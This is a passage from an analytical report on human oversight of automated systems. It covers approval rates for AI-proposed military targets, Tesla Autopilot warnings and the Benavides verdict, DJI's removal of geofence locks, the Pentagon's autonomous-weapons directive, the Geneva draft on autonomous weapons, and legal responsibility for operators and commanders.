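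This is closer to what an inquiry needs to know, because a random veto now earns credit only if it happens to be sensible. But the score depends heavily on the values somebody assigns. If all the values in the example were ten times smaller, the officer would face the same choice for the same reasons, yet approval would score about 0.67. An inquiry could use the method to rank the officer's options but should not rely much on the exact score.

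The measure also does not assess whether the officer's information was accurate. If the record for the school in Minab listed it only as a "naval facility", an officer could have been almost certain that the target was military and received a perfect score. That may be fair to the officer, but the score does not show whether they should have asked for a newer image, or who let the record go out of date.

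### When a high approval rate is a good sign

A high approval rate, like a high rate of overridden drug alerts, does not by itself show that people have stopped thinking. The reply to critics of these systems is that officers may approve nearly every proposed target because the proposals are good or because other people have already removed the bad ones.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and earlier reviewers remove 95 of the wrong ones. The last officer then sees 905 proposals, of which five are wrong. An officer who never makes a mistake would approve 900, or 99.4%, while one who never checks them would approve 100%. The approval rates are almost the same, even though only the first officer prevents the five wrongful attacks.

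Douer and Meyer's measure can show where in the process people affected the outcome. If the 1,000 proposals are half of all the candidates, the whole team has a share of 0.24, but the perfect last officer has only about 0.02. Investigators who looked only at that officer would miss most of the human contribution.

If nobody had reviewed the targets earlier, an officer who made no mistakes would approve 90% of them, and an approval rate close to 100% would be alarming. The reply therefore depends on whether anyone made those earlier checks. For Lavender, the army allegedly required no thorough check of the machine's reasons, and the reported error rate was 10%. If both claims are true, an officer who approved nearly every name almost certainly approved some mistakes. The Israeli military disputes this account of human involvement, and neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published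 its approval rates.

The reply is more plausible for Maven, because American targeting involves intelligence staff, lawyers and reviewers before the final order. Its plausibility also depends on the kind of target Maven proposes. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. If reviewers received such identifications unfiltered, they would have to reject about 40% of them. They should have to reject far fewer fixed sites taken from a list that analysts have maintained for years.

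The Minab strike shows that an earlier check can succeed and still not help the approver. An analyst had found the problem years before, but the finding never reached the people who planned the strike. Later reviews apparently added little, because nobody corrected the entry. Officials who cite earlier checks to defend a quick approval should be able to say what information each check used and how its result reached the approver.

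A more direct test would be to include proposals known to be wrong in an exercise. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are schools with a visible playground, which the software has labelled as barracks. An officer who rejects 18 of the 20 and one who rejects only two could both approve about 98% of all proposals, but only the first is doing the job well. The exercise could also vary the time available, to find out how much worse officers do with 20 seconds than with ten minutes.

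## Acknowledgement screens in cars and drones

No public record shows what was on American officers' screens when they approved targets in Iran. A 2019 car crash in Florida is far better documented. The driver had acknowledged the limits of Tesla's driver assistance before he first used it.

### What a Tesla driver had to accept

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system under the industry's classification, which means the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the driving.

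Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), issued before the trial in Benavides v. Tesla, describes how drivers of a 2019 Model S had to switch Autosteer on from the central touchscreen, with the car parked, before first using it. The touchscreen displayed an instruction to do so only if they were willing to watch the road closely and override the system at any time. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) describes this as a requirement to acknowledge and accept the system's limitations.

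Tesla drivers had to accept the acknowledgement screen for Autosteer only once. After that, each time they engaged Autosteer, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. If they overrode the cruise control with the accelerator for six seconds, another message warned that the cruise control would not brake. The car also sounded chimes when drivers were inattentive. A driver who ignored too many chimes got a "strikeout" and temporarily lost the use of Autopilot.

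Tesla put the most specific information in the owner's manual, which drivers could open on the touchscreen. It warned that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, that drivers should not use it where there might be pedestrians, and that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph. Drivers could enable Autosteer without opening the manual, and neither the order nor Tesla's motion mentions any test of whether they had understood the limits.

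### What the car allowed anyway

Tesla let drivers engage Autopilot on two-lane country roads, although the manual ruled out using it there. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond to the board's report. It argued in court that in a Level 2 car the driver decides when it is appropriate to use the system.

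In the three months George McGee owned his Model S before the crash, he received 23 strikeouts, about one every four days. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of the feature.

The car also limited cruise control to 45 mph on roads like the one where McGee crashed. A driver could exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator, and at least some Autopilot features would stay on. Both the strikeout and the speed limit were technical restrictions, but a driver acting alone could undo either one in seconds.

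### The safety regulator's findings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent nearly three years investigating whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. Its closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for example because it had too little data, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

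| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver disengaged Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, in 78 crashes the driver had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer away in time.

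NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a system that could do so much of the driving. Drivers came to trust Autopilot too much and misused it in ways Tesla could have foreseen. These figures are good evidence that many drivers were not paying attention. They cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA did not compare them with crashes per mile in cars without it.

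Hands on the wheel were a poor sign of attention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes from an earlier stage of the investigation in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the final minute, and four gave none at all. An inattentive driver could pass the car's check by holding the wheel, much as an operator can get through the Georgia Tech software by clicking "next".

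In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. It told NHTSA that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and sent out a software update with more effective warnings. The update did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. Quartz reports that NHTSA's reasons included crashes of updated cars and the agency's own preliminary tests. According to Judge Bloom's order, NHTSA told Tesla of 20 such crashes.

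### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving home to Key Largo in the dark with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car up to 62 mph. As he approached a T-junction, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

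The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about any of them or brake. Tesla says it had designed emergency braking only for obstacles in the car's own lane, as was normal at the time, and that in its tests none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided the collision.

The two sides counted the warnings differently. Tesla says that McGee received one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. The order says that he received the message about braking 66 seconds before the crash and no other alerts after it. Elsewhere, though, it mentions a visual alert when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. Both counts can be right only if most of the alerts came between 75 and 66 seconds before the crash. McGee would then have gone more than a minute without another alert and could have concluded that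 all was well.

### How each side used the driver's admissions

McGee's testimony helped Tesla in some respects. He said he knew that the car was not self-driving, that he had to stay in control of it even with Autopilot on, and that it would not stop for stop signs. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn him of a danger he already knew about, and that a better warning in the manual could not have helped because he had never read the manual.

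The victims' families relied on another part of McGee's testimony, in which he said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and had expected it to stop for a parked car. He could believe this and still accept that he was responsible. Judge Bloom reasoned similarly, holding that McGee's admission that he had a duty to pay attention did not settle whether he understood that the car might not brake if he didn't.

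McGee accepted the correct rule about his own conduct but wrongly predicted what the car would do. An acknowledgement step that tested him on the rule would not have exposed this mistake. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. McGee would have correctly answered that it could not. He would probably have failed a more specific question, such as "You are looking down and there is a parked car beyond the junction. Will your car stop?"

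Judge Bloom also found that the messages on the screen were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning that they could die if they didn't. Tesla answered in its later motion that it should not need to add a warning to follow its warnings. That seems partly fair, since every driver knows that crashes kill people, but a message about the car's likely failures would have told McGee something he didn't know. The manual contained several such messages, and its warnings appeared clear to the judge. Under Florida law, a driver's failure to read a warning normally defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate, unless the manufacturer is to blame for that failure. The families argued that the electronic manual was hard to access, and the judge left that question to the jury. Tesla pointed out that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his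 other cars either.

The weakest part of the families' case was causation. One of their experts, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Another, Mary Cummings, thought that McGee had become complacent because he trusted the car, but she acknowledged that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's message confused drivers. Three months of chimes had not prevented the crash, but Cummings thought that the 2023 update probably would have, because it would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

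### The verdict and the appeal

Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. Before it began, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the company had never faced a significant finding of liability over Autopilot in a case that went to judgment. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, gives the full damages, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts that Tesla owes:

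| Damages | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

Tesla owes about $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensation because the jury assigned it 33% of the fault. The jury's finding against McGee did not reduce the punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct and make up more than four-fifths of what it owes.

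Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that Florida allows punitive damages only for a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeal court had rejected them earlier in 2025 in a similar Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner. It also argued that evidence about its handling of the crash data and about statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had prejudiced the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

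Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed in support of Tesla, asks for a reversal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because the party with the smaller share of fault may still have been reckless. It is harder to say whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to meet Florida's standard for punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means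 the compensation Tesla itself owes, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that "Autopilot" had misled McGee about the car's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness.

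### Was McGee a moral crumple zone?

In warning about "moral crumple zones", Douer and Meyer borrow a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers.

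McGee does not fit the first half of this description well. He had a brake, a steering wheel and a clear road ahead, and the parties agreed that he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. The Patriot tactical director is a much better example, because he gave an order to prepare and was reprimanded after the system fired.

McGee gave up more control than he lost, because his car kept interrupting him with chimes and he repeatedly chose to reset it. One could still argue that control also requires attention, which is hard to keep up when a system steers well for weeks, and NHTSA's findings support this.

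The verdict does not fit the second half either, since the jury also blamed Tesla and ordered it to pay most of the damages. Tesla argued that McGee "alone caused the crash". Had the jury agreed, he would have taken all the blame for a collision that, on the jury's actual findings, Tesla's product helped cause. Even then, the case would have been an imperfect example, because McGee could have done so much to prevent the collision.

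One verdict is little evidence of how often drivers take the blame for a manufacturer. Fortune notes that suits against Tesla over crashes are usually dismissed or settled, so juries rarely divide the fault. Any moral crumple zones on the road are more likely to be in cases where nobody examines the car's data.

Apart from the question of control, McGee's promise to Tesla that he would watch the road did not bind Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had promised nothing. Florida lets bystanders sue a manufacturer for failing to warn the user of its product. A driver's acceptance can therefore be evidence about who was at fault, but it cannot waive the rights of the people he might hit.

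### DJI's three kinds of zone

DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, took the question of blocking further than Tesla did and then changed its mind. In 2013 it introduced a system called GEO, which compares a drone's position with a map of sensitive places such as airports and prisons. This is geofencing, the use of location data to restrict what a machine does. The system came to treat zones in three main ways:

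- In a warning zone, the app displayed a message and the pilot could fly. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a guide to mapping software that works with DJI drones, confirms that such zones needed no unlocking.
- In an authorisation zone, the drone stayed locked until a pilot with a verified account accepted responsibility for the flight. The pilot could do this without asking anybody's permission.
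- In a restricted zone, or no-fly zone, the pilot's acceptance was not enough. The pilot had to apply to DJI, wait while a person reviewed the application, and obtain an unlocking licence.

An authorisation zone resembles the Georgia Tech responsibility advisor because both make the machine available once an identified person accepts responsibility. A careless pilot could presumably unlock an authorisation zone about as easily as a careful pilot could. Unlocking a restricted zone required the agreement of someone other than the pilot.

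### Why DJI replaced its locks with warnings

DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps in the United States would show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead of DJI's own map, and that former restricted zones would become "enhanced warning zones". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* explains that the app still displays a warning in these areas, which can include airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, but no longer stops the flight. The law still requires pilots to get the FAA's permission to fly there.

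In a second article, DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had never made geofencing compulsory. Instead, they had required drones to broadcast an identifying signal, like an electronic number plate. DJI's map was based on international standards for airports and did not always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. A pilot could get the FAA's approval almost instantly through an automated service and then have to wait for DJI to review the same flight. DJI considered these delays unacceptable, particularly for emergency services.

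The argument about delays is the strongest, because a rescue team that already has official permission gains nothing from needing the manufacturer's approval too. But this argument supports unlocking the drone automatically when the FAA grants permission at least as much as it supports removing the lock. DJI does not discuss automatic unlocking in either article.

DJI also claims that GEO was always an educational tool and never one for enforcement, though preventing a drone from taking off beside a prison goes beyond education. According to DJI's announcement, the original aim was to prevent pilots from flying into restricted airspace unintentionally. A warning may be enough for a pilot who doesn't know where that airspace begins, provided they read it. It does little to stop a pilot who knowingly enters it, or one who dismisses every message by habit, as people did in the experiments on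 repeated warnings.

Critics focused on those pilots. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) says the change places full responsibility on operators. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) points out that pilots can bypass the warning, and suggests that a collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft raises doubts about whether some of them can follow the rules. That collision happened over Los Angeles on 9 January, four days before the change, so it shows that a drone could reach a firefighting aircraft under the old system.

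DJI says that similar changes in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but gives no incident figures. Counting incursions before and after January 2025 would not show whether the change increased risk, because the number of flights, identification rules and incident reporting may also have changed. Pilots also had to click "Update" to receive the new map, so the locks did not all disappear on the same day.

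Europe could provide a better test because DJI removed the locks there in stages, starting with Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, followed by Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare incursions per flight in countries with and without the locks during this period. If the rate rose in each group soon after DJI removed its locks, and not before, that would be fairly good evidence that the locks had been preventing some flights.

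### Warnings, acceptances and blocks

| Step | Civilian example | What can stop the action | What an investigator can learn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | DJI's enhanced warning zones, Tesla's chimes | The user's own decision | Whether the message appeared, if the system logged it |
| Acceptance of responsibility | DJI's authorisation zones, Tesla's first-use screen | The user's refusal to accept | Who accepted, when, and what the text was |
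| Technical block | DJI's former restricted zones | The machine, until somebody lifts the block | Who asked to lift it and who agreed |

The Georgia Tech design combines a warning with the second trigger pull, a responsibility advisor that records an acceptance, and an ethical governor that acts as a block. Only a block works when the operator isn't paying attention, so it is the best way to enforce prohibitions that a computer can check reliably, such as a ban on firing into a marked area around a hospital.

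The strength of a block depends on who can lift it. McGee could clear a strikeout by himself at the roadside, so in practice it was a long and irritating warning. DJI's restricted zones were harder to get around because a stranger had to approve the request. The two-person release in the Georgia Tech design falls between these, since the second person is the operator's superior.

A block can also be mistaken if it relies on wrong information. DJI's old map could stop a pilot from flying in airspace that the FAA considered open, and presumably could let a drone fly where the FAA restricted flight. An ethical governor with an outdated map would have the same problem, and its operators would want a quick way to bypass mistaken blocks, as DJI's customers did.

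The danger of a block also depends on when it happens. A drone that will not take off is safe on the ground, but a car that stopped steering at 60 mph would be dangerous, and a weapon that will not fire can leave soldiers undefended. A strict block would therefore be less risky for armed forces before launch than during an attack. For instance, the software might keep the weapon locked until the operator has correctly predicted what it will do in two or three situations under that day's rules. This would add a few minutes to most missions and would catch the kind of mistake McGee made.

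Tesla's log of 23 strikeouts was evidence against both McGee and the company. It showed that McGee was a careless driver, and that Tesla had the information to know this and let him carry on. Similarly, a military log of an operator rushing through the rules every night would count against the operator, but it would also make it hard for a commander with access to the log to claim that the operator had understood the rules.

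## What military directives and the Geneva talks require

The jury in the Tesla case could weigh what the driver had accepted because Florida law let the victims sue, but attacks in war come under different rules. Neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks requires operators to acknowledge anything. Both rely mostly on clear interfaces and training.

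### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both also require an interface that trained operators find "readily understandable", that gives feedback on the system's status, and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version changed some of the wording.

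| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable interface | No example | An example: clearly showing what the operator has to do and what the system will do |
| Feedback on status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that fits the operator's intentions | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant limits |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
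| Rules of engagement that training must cover | Those that apply | Those that apply or are "reasonably expected to be applicable" |

The new example in the first row describes what the Patriot tactical director lacked in 2003, when his order to ready the launchers led to a missile launch. Replacing "traceable" with "transparent" may also help operators, since a trace is mainly useful after the event, but the directive gives no reason for the change.

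The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and procedures. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The Department of Defense does not require operators to acknowledge their obligations by ticking a box, typing a name or repeating a rule, though a service could add such a step.

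Certification cannot cover a rule that a commander writes the night before a mission. The directive still requires the operator to follow that rule, and leaves the chain of command to make sure the operator has read it.

The central phrase is also intentionally vague. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. A crew with a minute before a missile lands cannot deliberate as long as a planner with a week. But this flexibility makes it hard to show that any particular screen falls short of the standard.

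The directive's main requirement is that the design allow operators to exercise judgement. If a console gives the operator ten minutes to read the rules and a button for refusing the mission, its designers have met this requirement, even if every operator presses "accept" within five seconds. Those operators may be in breach of a separate provision, which requires them to act with "appropriate care".

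A US Senate bill would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". To comply, the department would need evidence of what operators actually do. A log of five-second acceptances would then count against the department as well as the operators.

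### Weapons and software that escape the closest checks

Before the Pentagon fields certain autonomous weapons, its directive requires three senior officials to verify that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. This is the directive's nearest equivalent to a test of understanding, but it applies to the weapon as a whole and does not establish whether a particular operator understands the rules in force on a given mission.

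Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot would probably be exempt in its ordinary defensive role, even though its crews are the clearest example in this account of operators misunderstanding their weapon. The general rules on interfaces and training would still apply, but those three officials would not have to check that Patriot met them.

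The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

It is less clear whether the directive covers targeting software. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out possible targets to an operator or ranks the ones already selected, but it excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven does similar work but is unarmed, so it may fall outside the directive. If it does, the interface rules never applied to the screens on which officers approved targets in Iran. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

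### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer version than the 2023 text.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon a week after the memorandum. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, a reasonable question given the Patriot shootdowns.

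The Pentagon had already approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revision contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates an action, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice, while the passage about AI initiating actions concerns future systems.

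If machines begin to initiate attacks, the briefing before a mission will matter more, because a person monitoring dozens of engagements may have no better opportunity to notice a bad rule. A person who approves each target can also notice one when the machine first applies it, for example to a truckload of farm workers. Detailed procedures for the briefing are still mostly unwritten, at least in public. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers units five draft procedures because none have yet been released as formal doctrine.

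### The draft from Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so one determined government can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts has negotiated possible elements of a new instrument, set out in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

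The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It still covers a weapon if the operator has set the parameters of its targets, so someone who accepts an obligation to attack convoys and then launches the Georgia Tech robot has launched an autonomous weapon. Lavender and Maven would not be covered as long as a person actually selects the targets.

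The verbs vary in strength.

| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "It is prohibited" | Using these weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires |
| "Shall refrain" | Acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures |
| "Must" | Ensuring that individuals are accountable, preventing and suppressing violations, and investigating incidents |
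| "Is needed" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| "Should" | Providing "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance and training, and reducing automation bias as far as possible |

The provisions closest to an acknowledgement step are all in the last row. A state that built a confusing interface would be ignoring a recommendation. It could also break a binding rule if the interface left operators unable to anticipate the weapon's effects, because using such a weapon is prohibited.

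The phrase "is needed" is harder to classify. It reads as a statement of fact about what lawful use requires. The draft then lists measures that states "should" take, such as limiting how long a weapon operates and how many engagements it can undertake on its own. A later paragraph says that the prohibitions, requirements and measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use, so a government would apparently have to consider each recommended measure but could then decide against it.

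The legal force of even the "must" provisions depends on the type of instrument. The experts worked on the instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could become a treaty or a political declaration. In a declaration, the "must" provisions would create no new legal duties, but many would still bind states because they repeat the existing law of armed conflict.

Under the draft's training provision, states should train personnel "to understand" their instructions and the weapon's capabilities and limitations in the circumstances where they expect to use it. A course does not meet this standard if the operator leaves with the wrong idea of what the weapon will do. But the draft does not recommend testing the operator, or recording that the operator has received a rule.

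The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under the group's ground rules, no part of the December text had consensus until the whole text did. The verbs in that text are therefore good evidence of what governments were prepared to negotiate, but not of what they finally accepted.

### Two more years

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. States gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United Nations had wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Just Security.

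Governments disagree about wording as well as timing. The United States has used the phrase "good faith human judgement and care", which leaves out the word "control" that appears in the December draft. The difference matters when an operator acknowledges a rule before launch and then loses contact with the weapon, because the operator may have judged honestly and carefully but no longer controls it. It is also easier to show that a belief was honest than that it was sound. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, acted in good faith. The more objective part of the American standard therefore has to come from "care", and it is unclear how much checking that would require.

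Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. It voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a United Nations General Assembly committee in November 2023. Türkiye abstained, and 164 states, including the United States, voted in favour. The resolution did not create a treaty, so these votes are only a rough guide to what each government would accept in one.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people, and would limit the rest. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulation. States that seek a treaty have a strong argument about interfaces in particular, because a government can easily endorse "understandable" screens and still decide for itself what "understandable" means. Better wording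 would help, and so would an agreed test, which states could adopt without settling the larger dispute.

### What a signature can prove

A signed acknowledgement is evidence of what an operator was told before an attack, but a war crimes prosecutor usually needs evidence of what the operator knew and intended during it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise.

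Suppose that at six in the evening an operator signs a rule that forbids attacks on a working civilian clinic. At two in the morning, a drone the operator is supervising destroys the clinic.

| What happened at two o'clock | What the signature adds |
|---|---|
| The operator saw the clinic's red cross, had time to stop the attack and let it continue | It supports a case that other evidence, such as video from the console, would largely have to prove |
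| The software labelled the clinic a barracks, and the operator had no reason to doubt it | Almost nothing, because the operator did not know that the drone was attacking a clinic |
| The operator was not looking at the screen | It shows that the operator knew what to watch for, but not that they intended the attack |

The six o'clock log is identical in all three cases. Courts might also disagree about the operator who was not looking. In the case against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Carelessness alone does not meet the Rome Statute's general test, which is stricter.

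An operator's signature adds little to a case about the law of armed conflict, since ignorance of the law is rarely a defence. It adds more when the rule is a temporary order. Under Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor must prove that someone accused of disobeying an individual commander's order knew of it, and a typed name beside the exact text is good evidence of that. It is also useful in a case of dereliction of duty, where the question is whether the accused knew or should have known the duty. An acknowledgement log is therefore likely to be more useful for disciplining operators than for convicting them of war crimes.

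The same record can protect an operator. If the text at six o'clock listed the building as a barracks, the log supports the operator's account and leads investigators to whoever wrote the list. If the text contained an unlawful order to attack the clinic, the log is evidence against the superior who issued the order. The operator could still be liable, because obeying a manifestly unlawful order is no defence under the Rome Statute. To help in these ways, the log has to preserve what the operator saw, including maps and confidence levels, as well as the name and time.

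### Commanders, designers and the state

A commander who obtained signatures from every operator could still be criminally responsible for their crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander with effective control over troops is responsible in these circumstances:

- The commander knew that the troops were committing or about to commit crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.
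- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the troops properly.

The United States is not a party to the statute, but command responsibility also exists in customary international law. Requiring operators to acknowledge the ban on attacking clinics is a reasonable preventive measure, but it would not be enough if the commander later learned that operators were deliberately attacking clinics and did nothing. A log showing that operators accepted the rules within five seconds is poor evidence that a commander should have known about crimes, since people also rush through rules they mean to obey. Combined with reports of two earlier attacks on clinics, the log would be much stronger evidence.

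This form of responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate. If the software misidentified the clinic as a barracks and nobody acted criminally, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The commander may still be responsible for their own decision, such as launching the drone despite knowing that its software often made this error. Otherwise, the case comes close to the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow and Matthias.

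The Geneva draft would have states confirm that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". With an acknowledgement step, the danger is instead that superiors and manufacturers will treat the operator's signature as relieving them of responsibility. The draft gives little support for this, because it holds states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for their decisions across the weapon's whole life cycle. That would include an engineer who hid a known fault in the recognition software years before the operator signed. The Pentagon's directive likewise lists "faulty human-machine interaction" and coding errors, alongside human error, among the causes of a weapon's failure.

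The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. An operator cannot alter that by typing "I accept responsibility."

These responsibilities may not be enforceable in court. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeal court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families in a settlement with Iran. The law on wartime claims protected the companies regardless of anything the crew had signed. A jury could divide the fault between Tesla and its driver partly because no such rule applied.

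### What a compliance test would have to measure

If states agree on "understandable" interfaces, someone will have to determine whether a given interface qualifies. Puscas's study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research divides situational awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. Each needs its own test. An examiner could pause an exercise while a Patriot battery is in automatic mode with its launchers on standby and ask the following questions:

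| Ability | Question for the operator | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which mode is the battery in? | Automatic |
| Comprehension | Why has it not fired at the target it has selected? | No launcher is ready |
| Projection | What happens if you bring a launcher to ready? | It fires |

An operator who could answer the first question by reading a label might still get the last one wrong and kill a pilot. A test of whether operators can find information on the screen would therefore miss the most dangerous kind of misunderstanding.

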